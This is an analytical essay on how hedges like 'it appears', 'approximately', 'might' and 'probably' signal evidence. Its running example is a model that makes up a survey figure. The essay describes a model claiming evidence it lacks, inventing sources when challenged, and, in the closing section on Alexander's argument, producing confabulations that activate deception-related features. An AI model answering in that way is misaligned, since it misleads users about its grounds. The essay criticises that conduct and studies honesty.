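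How much contact a speaker needs depends on the claim. Rudolph, in *The Acquaintance inference with seem-reports*, had 719 people rate remarks by speakers who hadn't seen the person they were talking about. The raters marked down "Tom seems like he's cooking" compared with "It seems like Tom is cooking". They made no such distinction for "Tom seems like he's an experienced cook", which the speaker based on evenly chopped vegetables and a well-cooked roast. Rudolph's explanation is that a person's work can be as good a guide to a lasting trait as the sight of the person, but a poorer guide to what he is doing now. By the same reasoning, someone who says "it appears that 40% agreed" needn't have met any respondents, but she should have seen a count or a report of one. (The experiment was about seeing the person, so it doesn't show how people react to a speaker with no evidence of any kind.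 For that, the argument relies on linguists' judgements of what sounds right.)

### What goes wrong without evidence

If Ann says "It looks like Tom is cooking" without any evidence, something is clearly wrong, but accounts differ on what it is.

One account treats the evidence as part of what Ann says. Rudolph sets out a version of it in *A closer look at the perceptual source in copy raising constructions*, where "it seems like p" is true if perception of some x gives evidence that p. If Ann has perceived no such x, her statement is false. The survey answer would then be false even if exactly 40% agreed.

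Rudolph objects that things can look a certain way when nobody is looking. A rickety stage set would have looked rickety even if no one had ever seen it. If someone says "The set looks like it's falling apart", it makes no sense to reply that it doesn't, because no one has seen it.

The evidence might instead be a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted. "Mary stopped smoking" takes for granted that Mary used to smoke, and so does "Mary probably stopped smoking". Acquaintance, unlike that assumption, doesn't survive "probably", since a speaker can say "The set probably looks like it's falling apart" and add that a crew will demolish it before anyone sees it. Rudolph leaves open that acquaintance could be a special presupposition that words like "probably" remove. On that view, the survey answer is defective in the same way as saying that a lifelong non-smoker has stopped smoking,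 and a user who accepts it also accepts a false assumption.

On Rudolph's own account, a speaker needs the evidence in order to be sincere. She must believe that the cake contains gluten to say "The cake contains gluten" sincerely, even though the sentence isn't about her beliefs. Similarly, Ann must have a suitable experience to say "It looks like Tom is cooking" sincerely, even though the sentence isn't about her experiences. Rudolph follows Malte Willer and Christopher Kennedy in separating two conditions. Integrity requires a speaker to assert only what she is committed to, and grounding requires her to have the right sort of basis for it. A factual claim without grounding amounts to "bullshitting", in something like the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense.

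On this account, the model's sentence in the survey case could be true if the organisers' tally sheet shows 40%, because the sheet makes it appear that 40% agreed. The answer would still be misleading, because it implies that the model has a basis for the claim when it has none. Honesty, as defined earlier, covers a speaker's grounds as well as the facts, so the answer is dishonest on all three accounts. The accounts disagree only about whether it is a false statement, a statement with a false presupposition, or a possibly true statement that misleads.

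A speaker who says "it appears" claims to have evidence, rather than merely suggesting it. A mere suggestion can be withdrawn, as when I say "I ate some of the pizza", which suggests that I left some, and then add "in fact, I ate all of it". By contrast, Rudolph notes that "Tom looks like he's cooking, but I haven't seen him" sounds wrong.

These accounts deal mainly with sentences like "it looks like Tom is cooking", and applying them to "it appears that 40% agreed" takes some care, because nobody sees a percentage the way Ann sees a kitchen. Rudolph also discusses uses that don't require the relevant kind of perception, such as "Your argument looks like it still needs some work", said after listening to a talk without slides. She compares these uses to the endings that mark hearsay or inference in other languages. So the survey sentence still requires evidence, but that evidence might be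 a report or a calculation.

### Adding "but I have no evidence at all"

A simple test is to add a denial and see whether the result makes sense. The table gives two denials because hedges that behave alike with one can behave differently with the other.

| Answer | "... but I don't know that they did" | "... but I have no evidence at all, not even a report" |
|---|---|---|
| "40% agreed" | Absurd | Absurd |
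| "It appears that 40% agreed" | Fine | Absurd |
| "It seems that 40% agreed" | Fine | Absurd |
| "Apparently, 40% agreed" | Fine | Absurd |
| "Reportedly, 40% agreed" | Fine | Absurd |
| "Perhaps 40% agreed" | Fine | Fine |

A speaker who uses "appears", "seems" or "apparently" claims to have evidence for a statement without claiming to know that it is true. "Perhaps" implies neither evidence nor knowledge, which is a good reason not to put it in the same group.

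The words "not even a report" are needed because "evidence" can mean evidence of one's own. A journalist can sensibly say, "Reportedly he resigned, but I have no evidence of it." "It seems to me" is a weaker claim to evidence than "it seems", since people use it for opinions and hunches that hardly call for evidence, such as "It seems to me that the plan is unfair." With a survey percentage, though, it is hard to see what the hunch would be about.

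This is why "it appears that 40% agreed" can be worse than "my guess is 40%". Neither speaker claims to know the result, but the first claims to have evidence for it, while the second says nothing about evidence or implies that she has little. Under the positional norm, a model with no evidence can't use "appears" at all, however unsure it sounds.

The implied claim of evidence is also hard for the user to challenge. Rudolph points out that if A says "It looks like John is tired", B can't naturally reply "No, you haven't seen that". A user who answers "no, that's wrong" will seem to be disputing the 40% figure. To question the evidence, she has to ask what makes it appear so. If the model then tries to defend its answer, it will have to invent a source too.

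### Whether "it appears" has faded into politeness

This may seem too literal a reading of the words. People write "it appears that your payment is overdue" to be tactful, and a model may have picked up "it appears" as a courtesy. Words do lose their meanings. *Raising as grammaticalization* (De Haan, 2007) traces "seem" to a Middle English verb meaning "befit", and its German and Dutch counterparts, *scheinen* and *schijnen*, to verbs meaning "shine". German writers applied *scheinen* to the sun, then to gemstones, then to people who looked like angels, and eventually to anything that seemed to be so. German speakers today aren't thinking of light when they say that a plan *scheint* sensible.

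The meanings that faded, however, were "befit" and "shine", and these verbs came to indicate evidence. De Haan argues that a speaker who uses them asserts that there is evidence for a proposition, without saying how confident she is in it. (This is closest to the account on which the survey answer is simply false.) The verb keeps this meaning when it is reduced to a tag, as in the German *Er ist, scheints, nicht zuhause* ("he is, apparently, not at home"). Mélac (2022), in *The grammaticalization of evidentiality in English*, argues that English evidential expressions are becoming more grammatical. Loss of meaning is one sign of that process, so some fading is to be expected. But an expression can become a compulsory verb ending and still tell the listener where the information came from, as in Tariana.

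"Obviously" no longer reliably signals an inference from evidence. Carretero and colleagues found that speakers often use it without inferring anything, as when a television host watching a cook at work remarks that the black beans are canned too, "obviously". They found nothing comparable for "apparently". One radio host did use it as a joke, telling a comedian that someone "apparently" hadn't killed him, but the joke depends on the word's evidential meaning, since he was plainly alive and talking to her.

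Politeness doesn't do much to excuse the survey answer. Carretero and colleagues cite Laurel Brinton's observation that phrases like "it seems" can serve politeness in addition to their evidential meaning, so a polite "it seems" can still claim evidence. A clerk who writes "it appears that your payment is overdue" has the account in front of her and is tactfully claiming less than she knows. The model is claiming more evidence than it has.

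If the phrase had lost all its meaning, "It appears that approximately 40% agreed" would mean the same as "approximately 40% agreed". That is a plain statement, so it would still imply that the model knows the figure.

### Whether training patterns count as evidence

A better defence is that the model's evidence is what it learned in training. Carretero and colleagues define inferential evidence broadly enough to include inference from a speaker's knowledge. In one of their examples, an actor cast as an Austrian opera singer says that the people who cast him had "obviously" made a mistake, because he can't sing opera or speak the language. If he can infer that from what he knows, a model trained on hundreds of reports on cycle lane consultations might be able to infer a result.

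The actor, however, had a fact about the case itself, since they had given him the part. The model has only a base rate, and even a strong base rate doesn't seem to justify "apparently". A friend who hasn't heard the result of a lottery can say "your ticket probably lost", but "your ticket apparently lost" would make the holder think the friend had seen the numbers. The odds against the ticket are enormous, but "appears" and "apparently" call for evidence about this ticket or this survey in particular.

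Some languages do have a grammatical form that suits the model's position. Tuyuca, another Amazonian language, has a verb ending that marks a claim as a reasonable assumption. The nearest English word is probably "presumably". Even a rough base rate would justify a model in saying "presumably fewer than 90% agreed".

Information from the user can change this. If she mentions that hundreds of residents signed a petition against the cycle lane, the model can combine that fact with its general knowledge and fairly say "it appears that there was some opposition", but still not "it appears that approximately 40% agreed". If she mentions that most respondents backed the proposal, the model still can't use "it appears" for the 40% figure, because the phrase requires evidence for the claim and this is evidence against it.

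The survey case rules out any report of the survey in the training data, but a real model's data might contain one that the model can't reproduce. A person in that position says "apparently" to mean that she read it somewhere. The model could fairly say the same if its number came from the report, but it would need some way to distinguish such a number from one that merely sounds plausible.

Even if 40% was the likeliest continuation, that isn't enough to make "it appears" honest. Each of DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday was also a likely enough continuation when the model produced it. If that justified the hedge, "it appears" would be honest in front of almost anything a model could write, and users would learn nothing from it.

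### How well models choose such words

Even a model that has the right evidence must still pick the word that fits it. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested this with eight open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. In one experiment, a typical story has a toy hidden in a red, green or blue box. If the story rules out red and green, the toy "has to" be in the blue box. If it rules out only red, the toy "may" be there. The four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose the right expression 51% to 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. The four with 70 or 72 billion scored 80% to 95%. Adults in an earlier study with a similar task scored 97% to 100%.

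The weakest model, Qwen2-7B, got 51.2% of the questions right, but it got both questions right in only 2.4% of the pairs, each of which presented the same story with and without enough information. It must therefore have got exactly one question right in nearly every pair, as it would if it picked the same expression regardless of the story. Overall, the models did better when the answer was "has to" than when it was "may", so they tended to be too definite when the evidence left several possibilities open.

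A second experiment asked the models to choose between "I know", "I believe" and "I doubt" for statements about a short story in which characters move an object, sometimes without the others seeing. The smaller models were right 36% to 57% of the time and the larger ones 61% to 73%. No model got all eight statements right in more than 6% of cases. The models did much better on statements of fact than on statements about what a character would do given her beliefs.

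Li and colleagues conclude that models may express uncertainty badly partly because they have a poor grasp of the words, and not only because they misjudge how sure they are. Models are much better now than the ones tested, and current ones would probably answer the questions about boxes correctly. But the stories supplied all the relevant evidence and offered only two or three words to choose from. The choices didn't include "appears" or "apparently", which a model can use correctly only if it also keeps track of where its information came from.

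## "Approximately" and "around": numbers without a measurement

The other hedge in the survey answer, "approximately", differs from "it appears" because it makes the claim less precise without expressing doubt about it. A speaker who says "approximately 40% agreed" states flatly that the share was somewhere near 40%.

A speaker can say "it appears" and then deny knowing, but it is absurd to say "Approximately 40% agreed, but I don't know that approximately 40% did." "How do you know?" is also a good reply to "Approximately 40% agreed". In the notation used earlier, "I think" lowers *e*, the position that a sentence signals, while an approximator leaves *e* at knowledge and weakens the proposition.

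This is often useful, because weaker claims are easier to know. Somebody who looked round the hall during a show of hands can't know that exactly 40% agreed, but she may well know that roughly 40% did. The model in the survey case has no evidence for either claim. Its full answer, "it appears that approximately 40% agreed", implies that it has evidence for the weaker one, so the user may well assume it found a figure like 41.3% in a source that might not be reliable.

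### Loosening a number and doubting a claim

Sauerland and Stateva's *Scalar vs. Epistemic Vagueness* separates words that adjust precision on a scale, such as "approximately", "roughly" and "exactly", from words that express uncertainty, such as "maybe" and "definitely". They point out that we can say John cooked "approximately fifty tapas" or "maybe Beef Stroganoff", but not "approximately Beef Stroganoff". If "approximately" expressed doubt, it should work with the stroganoff too. It needs a scale because it only changes how much of the scale a number covers.

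On their account, people can divide a scale into intervals of different sizes, and a number can stand for any interval that contains it. "5 metres" might cover everything from 4.95 to 5.05 metres, or from 4.5 to 5.5. "Exactly" picks the finest division relevant in the conversation and "approximately" picks the coarsest. This explains why "approximately 49 tapas" sounds odd. On a coarse division, 49 and 50 fall in the same interval, and speakers use the shorter expression, "fifty", for it.

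Readers normally take a bare round number as a coarse interval. If "40% agreed" already covers something like 35 to 45%, then "approximately" mainly stops the user from reading it more strictly, and it excuses less than it seems to. In *Natural language of uncertainty*, Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015) likewise note that a reasonable reader of "1000 people came to the protest" won't assume exactly 1000. They also measured the ranges that people associate with different approximators. The ranges depended on the size and roundness of the number, but varied much less from word to word than one might expect. Replacing "approximately" with "roughly" therefore probably wouldn't improve the model's answer much.

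### What a hearer learns from "around 40%"

Égré, Spector and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Optimality of Vagueness* that a fixed interval is too rigid to capture what "around" means. If a speaker says that around 20 people came and the true number was 26 or 27, she hasn't necessarily said anything false, even if everyone is counting in tens. They also think that "around" tells the hearer something that an interval doesn't. An organiser asked how many people will attend a lecture might say "between 20 and 40" or "around 30". The first answer treats every number in the range alike, but the second suggests that she thinks numbers near 30 are likelier than numbers near 20 or 40.

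Their model derives this from the hearer's uncertainty about the width. "Around *n*" means that the value lies somewhere in [*n* − *k*, *n* + *k*], but nobody has told the hearer what *k* is. A possible value *j* falls inside the interval only if *k* is at least as large as the distance between *n* and *j*. So, by Bayes' rule:

P(value is *j*, given "around *n*") ∝ P(value is *j*) × P(*k* ≥ |*n* − *j*|)

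The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(value is *j*) is the probability that the hearer gave to *j* beforehand. If *n* is 40, the value 40 is inside the interval whatever *k* is, 41 is inside unless *k* is zero, and 80 is inside only if *k* is at least 40. The phrase therefore shifts the odds towards whichever of two values is nearer to 40, whatever the hearer believed beforehand, provided that some of the widths she considers possible include the nearer value and not the other.

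For the survey case, suppose the user considers every whole percentage from 0 to 80 equally likely, and every *k* from 0 to 40 too. The formula then gives each value *j* a probability of (41 − |40 − *j*|)/41², with these results:

| Distance of the true share from 40% | Before the answer | After "around 40%" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points or less | 26% | 45% |
| 11 to 20 points | 25% | 30% |
| More than 20 points | 49% | 25% |

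The user is now nearly twice as confident that the share is within 10 points of 40%. If the model's distribution was as flat as hers was before she read the answer, the model had no information about the survey to justify that increase.

These assumptions favor the model. A share can be anything up to 100%, and a user who starts with that whole range goes from 21% to 45% confidence that the share is within 10 points of 40%. People also tend to read "around" more narrowly. Égré and colleagues mention that when Ferson and colleagues asked for the largest range compatible with such phrases, the answers were much narrower than zero to twice the number. If the user assumes that *k* is at most 20, her confidence rises to 75%.

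An experiment supports this interpretation of "around". In *Precisifying approximation*, Hénot-Mortier, Égré and colleagues (2022) told 145 people that around 40, 50 or 60 guests had come to a party. Each participant gave a range for the true number, then weighted the numbers in that range by how likely they seemed. They did the same for "between *x* and *y*", with their own earlier limits as *x* and *y*. Participants put more weight on central numbers after "around" than after "between", a medium-sized effect. However, everyone did the "around" tasks first, so the order may have contributed to the difference.

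### Who should say "around"

Égré and colleagues designed their model to explain why vague language is useful. They argue that a vague word can be more informative than any precise range because it conveys the shape of the speaker's uncertainty. The common explanation that vague claims are safer is not enough, since a precise claim like "there were between 2 and 97 guests" is also very safe.

*Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) describes a speaker estimating attendance in tens, from 0 to 80. She gives 40 a probability of 64%, 30 and 50 a probability of 16% each, and 10, 20, 60 and 70 about 1% each. She rules out only 0 and 80. The narrowest range she can state without risking a falsehood is "between 10 and 70", but a hearer would then consider 10 as likely as 40. "Around 40" doesn't rule out 0 or 80, yet it leaves the hearer's beliefs closer to hers. Égré and Spector measure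 the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It is 0.89 after "between 10 and 70" and 0.65 after "around 40".

The result is the opposite for a speaker who has no idea and considers all nine numbers equally likely. "Between 0 and 80" conveys her beliefs perfectly, with a divergence of zero. "Around 40" raises the divergence to about 0.14, so the hearer would be worse informed about her beliefs than if she had said nothing.

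Égré and colleagues also simulated speakers who usually, but not always, choose the best phrase for a number from 0 to 8. Speakers who considered every number equally likely said "between 0 and 8" 93% of the time and "around 4" 7% of the time. Speakers who considered 4 the most likely said "around 4" 86% of the time. After several rounds in which speaker and hearer each took the other's reasoning into account, the first group almost never said "around 4" and the second group said it 99% of the time. The exact percentages depend on settings they chose for illustration. But if speakers behave even roughly like this, a hearer can infer from "around 40%" that the speaker's belief peaks near 40%, and the positional norm would then require her to have such a belief.

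The most likely number for a language model to write next may have been 40, but that alone doesn't meet this requirement, just as it didn't justify "it appears". Without a useful base rate, 40 may have been the most likely number only because writers like round numbers.

### When "approximately" is honest

The simplest honest use of these words is to round a measurement. If the organisers counted 412 supporters among 1,023 respondents, the share is 40.3%, and "approximately 40%" is a sensible way to report it. Égré and colleagues acknowledge that the model of "around" leaves out speakers who know the exact figure. A teacher who knows that 19 children came to class may say "around 20". "Around 18" would be strange from her and would suggest that she hadn't counted. With a round number like 40%, the user can't tell whether the speaker has counted or is estimating. Égré and colleagues add that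 "approximately" may be more natural than "around" for someone who knows the exact figure, so "approximately" in the survey answer may suggest a count more strongly than "around" would.

A speaker can also say "roughly" honestly without any measurement, if she shows how she got the number. Suppose the user asks how many people returned the survey form, and mentions that the town has 20,000 residents and that the organisers sent one form to each household. The model could reason as follows:

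- If the average household has 2.5 people, there are 8,000 households.
- If 10% of them replied, the organisers received 800 forms.
- If 3% replied, they received 240, and if 30% replied, 2,400.

It could then answer "roughly 800, though a few hundred or a couple of thousand are also possible". This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the wording makes that clear. The user can see that the response rate is the weak point, and she can redo the sum if she knows the real rate.

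The same method can produce a figure for agreement. If 5% of respondents cycle every day and all of them agree, 60% mainly drive and 30% of those agree, and half of everyone else agrees, the total is 5 + 18 + 17.5, or 40.5%. This is much weaker than the estimate of the forms, because nearly all of it depends on guesses about opinion. If half of the drivers agreed, the total would be 52.5%, a majority for the proposal. The user can see how little supports the answer as long as the model labels these figures as assumptions, but presenting them as facts about the town adds several fabrications to the original one. The model also has to choose the assumptions before calculating the total, because adjusting this many numbers can produce almost any percentage.

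An estimate can show its steps and still give a range that is too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tested models on Fermi problems, which ask for order-of-magnitude estimates, and requested ranges that should contain the right answer a given share of the time, such as 95%. The models' ranges contained it less often than requested, and beyond a certain point, asking for more confidence often made little difference. The paper describes a statistical method for correcting the ranges, but a user reading a single answer can't apply it and is better off checking the assumptions than trusting the range.

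In the remaining case, the speaker's belief peaks near 40%, but the speaker can't break it down into steps. Égré and colleagues would allow "around 40%" here, whereas the knowledge norm would require the speaker to know that the share was near 40%. If the speaker's base rate is as informative as a survey of five people, two of whom agreed, it gives about a 40% chance that the share is within 10 points of 40%. A user who reads the phrase very loosely would put that chance at 45%, as the table shows, so the phrase would be roughly fair to them. It would mislead a user who reads it more narrowly and puts the chance at 75%.

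### Vagueness and lying

*Lying, Deception and Strategic Omission* (Icard, 2019) includes a chapter, written with Paul Égré, on how both honest and dishonest speakers can use vagueness. In their example of an honest use, you come home from a party and someone asks how many people were there. You are sure only that there were more than 20 and fewer than 200. "Between 20 and 200" is true but tells them very little. "At least 100" is more useful but false if 93 people came. "About 100" is useful and still acceptable if 93 came, so being vague has kept you truthful.

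Speakers who know the exact figure can use the same words to hide it. In another of their examples, you paid 220,000 euros for a flat and your neighbours ask the price. "Around 200,000 euros" is true and fairly informative, while "between 50,000 euros and 300,000 euros" is true but designed to tell them almost nothing. A plain "200,000 euros" may be acceptable rounding, but it misleads if you say it to make them think you paid less. A survey organiser who knows that 46% agreed could say "about half" and conceal that the proposal failed to win a majority.

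The model in the survey case is unlike the organiser, because it isn't hiding a figure, and unlike the honest guest, because she was at the party. Icard and Égré defend the guest with Paul Grice's rule about evidence as well as his rule against falsehood, since a vague answer spares her from saying something false, or something true that she can't justify. But a vague answer only does this if the speaker has justification for the vaguer claim. If the model says "approximately 40%" and the count turns out to be 41%, its answer was true without justification, just as "40%" would have been if the count had been exactly 40%.

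The answer misrepresents its grounds, which is enough to make it dishonest in the sense used here. That doesn't make it a lie. They define lying as deliberately saying something false, or something one thinks is false, and the model may not have thought any figure was false.

### Whether a wide enough "approximately" is always true

An obvious objection is that "approximately" has no fixed limits, so some interval around 40% will always include the true share. If 71% agreed, an interval of 31 points on either side would include it. A model that says "approximately 40%" can then never be wrong, and it seems harsh to call a statement dishonest when it can't be false.

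In ordinary use, "approximately 40%" can be false. Nobody would accept it as a description of 71%. The phrase has limits, even though they aren't sharp. Someone could argue that if 41% is approximately 40%, then so is 42%, and so on up to 71%. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap, and the same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap. Each step makes the phrase only slightly less suitable, but thirty-one such steps add up. Icard and Égré make a similar point about a doctor who says that symptoms will go away "fairly soon". The doctor is less likely to face complaints than one who says "by midnight", but a patient who is still ill a month later may reasonably say that the doctor was wrong.

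Icard and Égré also describe a defence of this kind by Ferrero, which a customer in California sued for advertising its chocolate spread as healthy. The company replied that eating chocolate has health benefits. "Healthy" is vague enough for the claim to be true in some respect, but Icard and Égré think one can still legitimately call it a lie, because people who hear "healthy" without qualification expect a product that is more healthy than unhealthy. Similarly, a user who reads "approximately 40%" expects a share near 40%, so an interval wide enough to make the words true doesn't help her.

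Even if the words were true whatever the share was, they would still affect what the user believes. Egre and Verheyen (2018) accept that some interval always makes "around 50" true, but argue that the statement is informative because the hearer should infer that the speaker considers 50 likelier than other values. The table for the survey case includes intervals as wide as 0 to 80%, and the user's confidence that the share is within 10 points of 40% still rises from 26% to 45%. A statement that is certain to be true can therefore mislead her about what evidence the model has.

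The defence would also justify any other number. If "approximately 40% agreed" is true whatever the result, then so is "approximately 60% agreed", and the model could give both to the same user. She would take them as a contradiction and ask which was right. A speaker with no reason to prefer 40 to 60 can say "somewhere between 0 and 100%", which really is true whatever the result and doesn't favour any number.

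## "Might", "probably" and open guesses

A model that knows nothing about the survey can't honestly say "it appears" or "approximately", since both suggest that it has some evidence. "It might be 40%" seems safer, because philosophers usually take "might" to mean that the speaker's information doesn't rule something out, and a model that has seen nothing about the survey can't rule out 40%. But the less a speaker knows, the more of these sentences are true, and a speaker with no information could say "it might be" of nearly every figure from 0 to 100%.

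### What "might" conveys

People who say "might" care about more than truth, or they would make the vaguest claims they could. *Guessing as Compression* gives the example of someone who sees a small bird. The bird is at least as likely to be "a sparrow or an ostrich" as to be a sparrow, but saying "It might be a sparrow or an ostrich" is absurd, because there is no reason to mention ostriches.

In *Attention! Might in Inquisitive Semantics* (2009), Ciardelli, Groenendijk and Roelofsen propose that a "might" sentence draws attention to a possibility. "John might be in London" doesn't inform anyone that he is there. It isn't a question either, since "OK" is a suitable reply to it but not to "Is John in London?", as *Attentive might* points out. What it does is get the listener to think about London. (Simply mentioning London may be enough for that, in which case the effect doesn't depend on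 the word "might".)

A possibility can be worth mentioning because it is likely or because it matters. Suppose the council will drop the proposal if support is 40% or lower. The answer "it might be 40%, and then the council would drop the proposal" could be useful even if the model has no information about the result. "It might be 40%" is also harmless if the user asks "Could it be 40%?", because she picked the figure herself.

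In the survey case, however, she only asked what share agreed, and the model brought up 40%. She will naturally assume that 40% is more likely than the figures it didn't mention. If the model has no reason to think so, its answer would break Anthropic's rule against technically true but misleading statements. "It might be 40%, or 15%, or 80%" is just as true and doesn't suggest that one figure is more likely than the others.

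### What "probably" requires

"Probably" is harder to satisfy. In *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), the philosopher Sarah Moss argues that people can believe, assert and know probabilistic contents as well as plain facts. The content of "it's probably raining" is, roughly, the set of all probability assignments that give rain more than one half. A speaker who says this can be right or wrong to be that confident, and she isn't describing her own state of mind. Under the knowledge norm, she must know this content to assert it, so the probability has to be above one half and her evidence has to support it. A gambler who is 70% sure a horse will win because he dreamt about it doesn't know that it will probably win.

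A base rate can meet this standard if the claim is loose enough. With the five-person base rate used earlier, the probabilities are:

| Claim | Probability | Does it allow "probably"? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% agreed, to the nearest whole number | 2% | No |
| Between 30 and 50% agreed | 40% | No |
| Between 27 and 53% agreed | 51% | Barely |
| Less than half agreed | 66% | Yes |

"Probably less than half agreed" therefore seems fine only if the model has the right base rate. Perhaps most proposals for cycle lanes fail to win a majority, while most proposals from this council succeed. The survey belongs to both classes, which support opposite guesses. The reports in the training data may also be unrepresentative, because newspapers are more likely to report a row than a quiet approval. A model without a good reason to rely on one class over the other lacks good grounds for saying that the share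 was probably below half, even if it happens to assign that a probability of 66%.

"Probably" doesn't always require a chance of more than one half. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, describe an election with five candidates in which Joe has a 45% chance and his nearest rival 25%. Asked who will win, people can naturally reply "Probably Joe". Mandelkern and Dorst think that "probably" can mark the speaker's guess. On that reading, a model could say "probably 40%" whenever 40% was slightly likelier than any other figure, even if it had only a 2% chance of being right. But Joe's chance was close to one half, and a user who reads "probably 40%" would hardly expect a chance as low as 2%, so the stricter requirement is fairer for percentages.

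### Equal chances

A model without even a base rate might appeal to the principle of indifference, which gives every option the same probability when nothing favours any of them. It works well for a die, because a die has six faces and everybody divides the outcomes in the same way. A survey result can be divided in many ways. Here is what the principle implies about whether 30 to 50% of respondents agreed:

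| Options treated as equally likely | Chance of 30 to 50% |
|---|---|
| In that range, or outside it | 50% |
| Below it, in it, or above it | 33% |
| Each whole percentage from 0 to 100 | 21% |
| Every way in which ten respondents could each answer yes or no | 57% |

In the last row, ten forms can be filled in 1,024 ways, and 582 of those contain three, four or five yeses. Counting this way could justify the answer "probably between 30 and 50%", while counting whole percentages would require "probably not", though neither count uses any information about the town. Whole percentages and individual respondents both seem natural enough ways to divide the possibilities here, which is a problem for any defender of the principle who insists that only one division is natural.

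The principle can produce the 40% figure. Suppose the form offered five boxes: strongly agree, agree, neither, disagree and strongly disagree. If the model assumes each box was equally popular, it will expect 40% to have agreed, because two of the five boxes count as agreement. On a form with only "yes" and "no", the same reasoning gives 50%, and adding "don't know" makes it 33%. These figures depend on the design of the form, not on what anybody thinks of the proposal. So a model can use indifference to choose a number when someone demands one, but not to justify "probably", which requires evidence.

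### What makes a guess good

An open guess seems to need much less. People make guesses they think are probably wrong, and nobody minds. But some guesses are clearly better than others, and Dorst and Mandelkern try to explain why in *Good Guesses* (2021).

In their main example, Latif has to choose between four law schools. Going by past applicants, he has a 38% chance of choosing Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". "Not Yale" is strange, even though it has a 62% chance of being right. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is also strange, although slightly more likely to be right than "Yale or Harvard". A good guess can leave out the less likely answers, but it shouldn't include an answer while leaving out a more likely one.

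Dorst and Mandelkern explain this as a trade between accuracy and informativeness. A guess is worth nothing if it is false, and if it is true, it is worth more the more possibilities it rules out. Its expected value is

P × *J*^*Q*

where P is the probability that the guess is true, *Q* is the proportion of possible answers it rules out, and *J* is a number, 1 or higher, for how much the guesser values being informative. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its value is 0.38 × *J*^0.75. "Yale or Harvard" is worth 0.68 × *J*^0.5. If *J* is above about 10.25, "Yale" is the best guess. Between 2.80 and 10.25 it is "Yale or Harvard", and lower values favour naming three schools or all four. No value of *J* makes "not Yale" the best.

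The same formula applies to the survey, with the 101 whole percentages as the possible answers. With the five-person base rate, 40% is the most likely figure, so it is a permissible guess. But it is a better guess than "40 or 41%" only if *J* is above 10^30, because adding a second figure nearly doubles the chance of being right and loses hardly any information. A guesser with a *J* of 11, who would say "Yale" about Latif, should guess that the share was between about 24 and 58%. A range is therefore the better guess unless the user wants a single number.

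If the user wants a guess, the model can reasonably give one. Dorst and Mandelkern distinguish what a person guesses privately from what it makes sense to say. For example, if a bully will punch someone unless she names the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, she should say "457", or any other number, even if she has very little idea how many there are.

Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that the formula violates some plausible constraints on good guesses and proposes a different way to trade accuracy against specificity. Linnemann and Azhar (2024) offer another alternative in *Better permissible guesses*. The figure of 10^30 depends on the formula, but even without it, a wide range suits weak evidence.

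For a model with no information, all 101 percentages are equally likely. Dorst and Mandelkern allow guesses in a tie, since it is fine to guess that a fair coin will land heads. They do think a guess sounds odd when it includes some options and leaves out others that are just as likely, because nothing recommends it over the alternatives. The coin guess is acceptable because everybody knows that tails was just as likely. The user doesn't know that the survey percentages were equally likely for the model, so if it answers "my guess is 40%", she may well assume there was some reason to choose 40 over 60.

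### Whether a plain statement can be a guess

Mandelkern and Dorst go further and argue that a plain statement often needs no more support than a guess. They build on John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre, who argued the same about belief. If Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each, it is natural to think that Claire will win, although her chance is only one in four. Mandelkern and Dorst say that someone asked who will win can also reply, "It'll be Claire. She bought 500 tickets!"

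Mandelkern and Dorst's clearest case is a game show. A contestant says she knows only that the Seven Years' War began in the 1700s. The host tells her to guess, and she answers, "The war started in 1760." Nothing seems wrong with her answer, even though she has just said she doesn't know the year, so giving it can't require knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst also point out that we usually ask for information with "What do you think?" and rarely with "What are you certain of?" When somebody says that John will bring Indian food, we report that she thinks so, not that she is sure.

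They have to explain why the contestant still can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." If knowledge were the issue, they argue, her plain answer should sound just as bad. They suggest that a speaker has to act as if she were certain while making a statement but can stop immediately afterwards, so she can give the date and add in a new sentence that it is only her best guess. They admit they don't know why such a rule would exist.

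If they are right, the knowledge norm is much too strict, and "40% agreed" might be an acceptable way to state a guess. Benton and van Elswyk reply that assertion is as strong as ever, and that a plain statement can signal knowledge even when people excuse the speaker for not having it. The host can hardly complain that the contestant doesn't know, because he pressed her to answer, just as a teacher who encourages half-baked ideas can't then demand proof of them. The people Benton and van Elswyk asked about the example preferred "My guess is that the war started in 1760" to the plain sentence. This makes sense if the plain sentence signals the knowledge she has just denied having.

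They also raise a problem about quality. If speakers only have to act certain, something else must stop them from acting certain about anything they like, and Benton and van Elswyk think a knowledge requirement does this best. Mandelkern and Dorst instead require speakers to say the strongest thing they believe about the question. But they take belief to be no stronger than a best guess, so their requirement wouldn't protect a user from a confident answer with a 2% chance of being right.

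Everyone in the studio knows the contestant is guessing, but the user doesn't know the model is. Mandelkern and Dorst themselves say that standards vary with the setting, and that a witness under oath shouldn't just say what she thinks. Both sides can accept "my guess is 40%", and they disagree only about whether the speaker may leave out "my guess is".

### Whether model errors are guesses

Scott Alexander, in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026), argues that models are guessing when they make things up. As a schoolboy, he guessed on multiple-choice questions but never on short-answer ones, even though "Thomas Edison" would occasionally have been the right answer when a question asked who invented something. He would have been even more embarrassed to write an essay claiming that the cotton gin turned cotton into cheap gin and citing a made-up historian. He says that models feel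 no such embarrassment and that their training rewards lucky guesses. He therefore thinks the word "hallucination" makes an ordinary strategy sound like madness.

Alexander originally called these errors lies in his title. He cites research in which features associated with deception become active inside a model while it is making something up, and infers that the model knows what it is doing. He dropped the word "lies" because he thinks the model has no better answer to hide and is giving its best guess, while knowing that the guess is very unlikely to be right.

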